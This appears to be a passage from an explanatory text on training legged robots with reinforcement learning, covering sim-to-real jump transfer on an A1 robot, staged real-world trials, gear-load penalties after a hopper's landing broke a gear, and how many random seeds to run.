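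Another controller's failure is equally weak evidence. The A1 had to jump onto a box 20 cm high and 50 cm away. With a controller that repeatedly planned a short way ahead using a simplified model, it jumped only 40 cm and fell in front of the box. It reached the box when Nguyen and colleagues used a method that corrected the jump after each attempt.

A plan can also satisfy every limit in the model and still fail on the robot. A 40 cm jump learned in simulation covered only 19 cm when first tried on the A1 robot. The jump would have looked like an exploit if testing had stopped there. After nine more trials, in which the method adjusted the forces at the feet, the robot jumped the full 40 cm. When a skill first transfers poorly, it is therefore worth trying to correct it before tightening the simulator's limits.

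### Staged trials on the robot

Testing on the real robot is the most direct way to tell whether a conservative setting prevented an exploit or removed a skill, and increasing the difficulty in small steps reduces the risk. After the 40 cm jump, the A1 learned to jump 50 and 60 cm and to reach two boxes, taking at most nine trials for each target. Learning each target from scratch on the robot took 15 to 19 trials.

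The researchers also changed what the method corrected as the trials went on. When the robot learned a jump from scratch, the method corrected only the push-off in the first five trials, added the flight in the next five, and corrected only the landing after that. In simulation, they compared this with correcting the whole path from the start. Over 20 trials in each of three conditions, correcting the whole path led to between three and six landings tilted by more than 70°, which they considered too steep for a safe recovery, while the staged version had none.

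Each step also shows whether the next one is likely to work. Suppose the simulator predicts jumps of 10, 20 and 30 cm for three commands, and the robot jumps 9, 18 and 27 cm. Each jump is 10% shorter than predicted, so a slightly larger command will probably work. If the robot instead jumps 9, 15 and 16 cm, it has reached a limit that the simulator doesn't include. Hound's policy trained without the motor envelope followed the second pattern, as its reward on the robot fell further below its simulated reward when the treadmill sped up.

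If a robot is too expensive to risk even on small jumps, the engineer can test a single motor or leg on a bench at the torques and speeds the motion needs. This can show that a motor cannot produce the required torque, but not whether the whole robot would keep its balance. If it is still unclear whether the robot can perform the motion, keeping the strict setting may be sensible, as long as the engineer records the motion as untested rather than as an exploit.

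### Motions that damage the robot

A robot may be able to perform a motion only a few times before something breaks. The hopper completed its first real flip, but on the second trial the landing broke a gear in its ankle. The reward already penalised hard impacts with the ground. However, two motors drive the ankle through a linkage, which can concentrate the force of a landing on one of them.

Kang and colleagues therefore penalized the load that ground contact puts on each motor's gears, and gave the episode a 50% chance of ending whenever the load passed a critical level. Under the new policy, the robot landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak torque on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 Nm, and the robot completed eight flips without failing.

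The added penalty restricted the policy but preserved the skill. If the engineers had instead relaxed the policy's other limits because the first flip succeeded, they would have risked breaking more gears. But eight flips are too few to establish durability. Even if every flip carried the same risk, eight successes in a row would be consistent with a breakage rate of up to 31% per flip at the 95% confidence level, and wear can raise the risk with each landing. For violent motions, the reference score should include how many times the robot can repeat the motion before it needs a repair.

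### Too few training runs

Reinforcement learning can give different results when only the random seed changes. Suppose a policy learns to jump in half of all training runs, whatever the settings. With one strict and one relaxed run, the chance that only the relaxed policy jumps is 1 in 4, and the engineer would then wrongly blame the strict settings. With five runs of each, the chance that every relaxed policy jumps and no strict policy does is 1 in 1,024.

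Zhao and colleagues recommend at least five seeds before drawing conclusions. But if none of five strict runs produces a jump, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the same confidence level. In that case, it is more informative to take a policy that already jumps and train it further under the strict settings than to do a sixth run from scratch, because this tests whether the jump can survive without relying on training to find it again.
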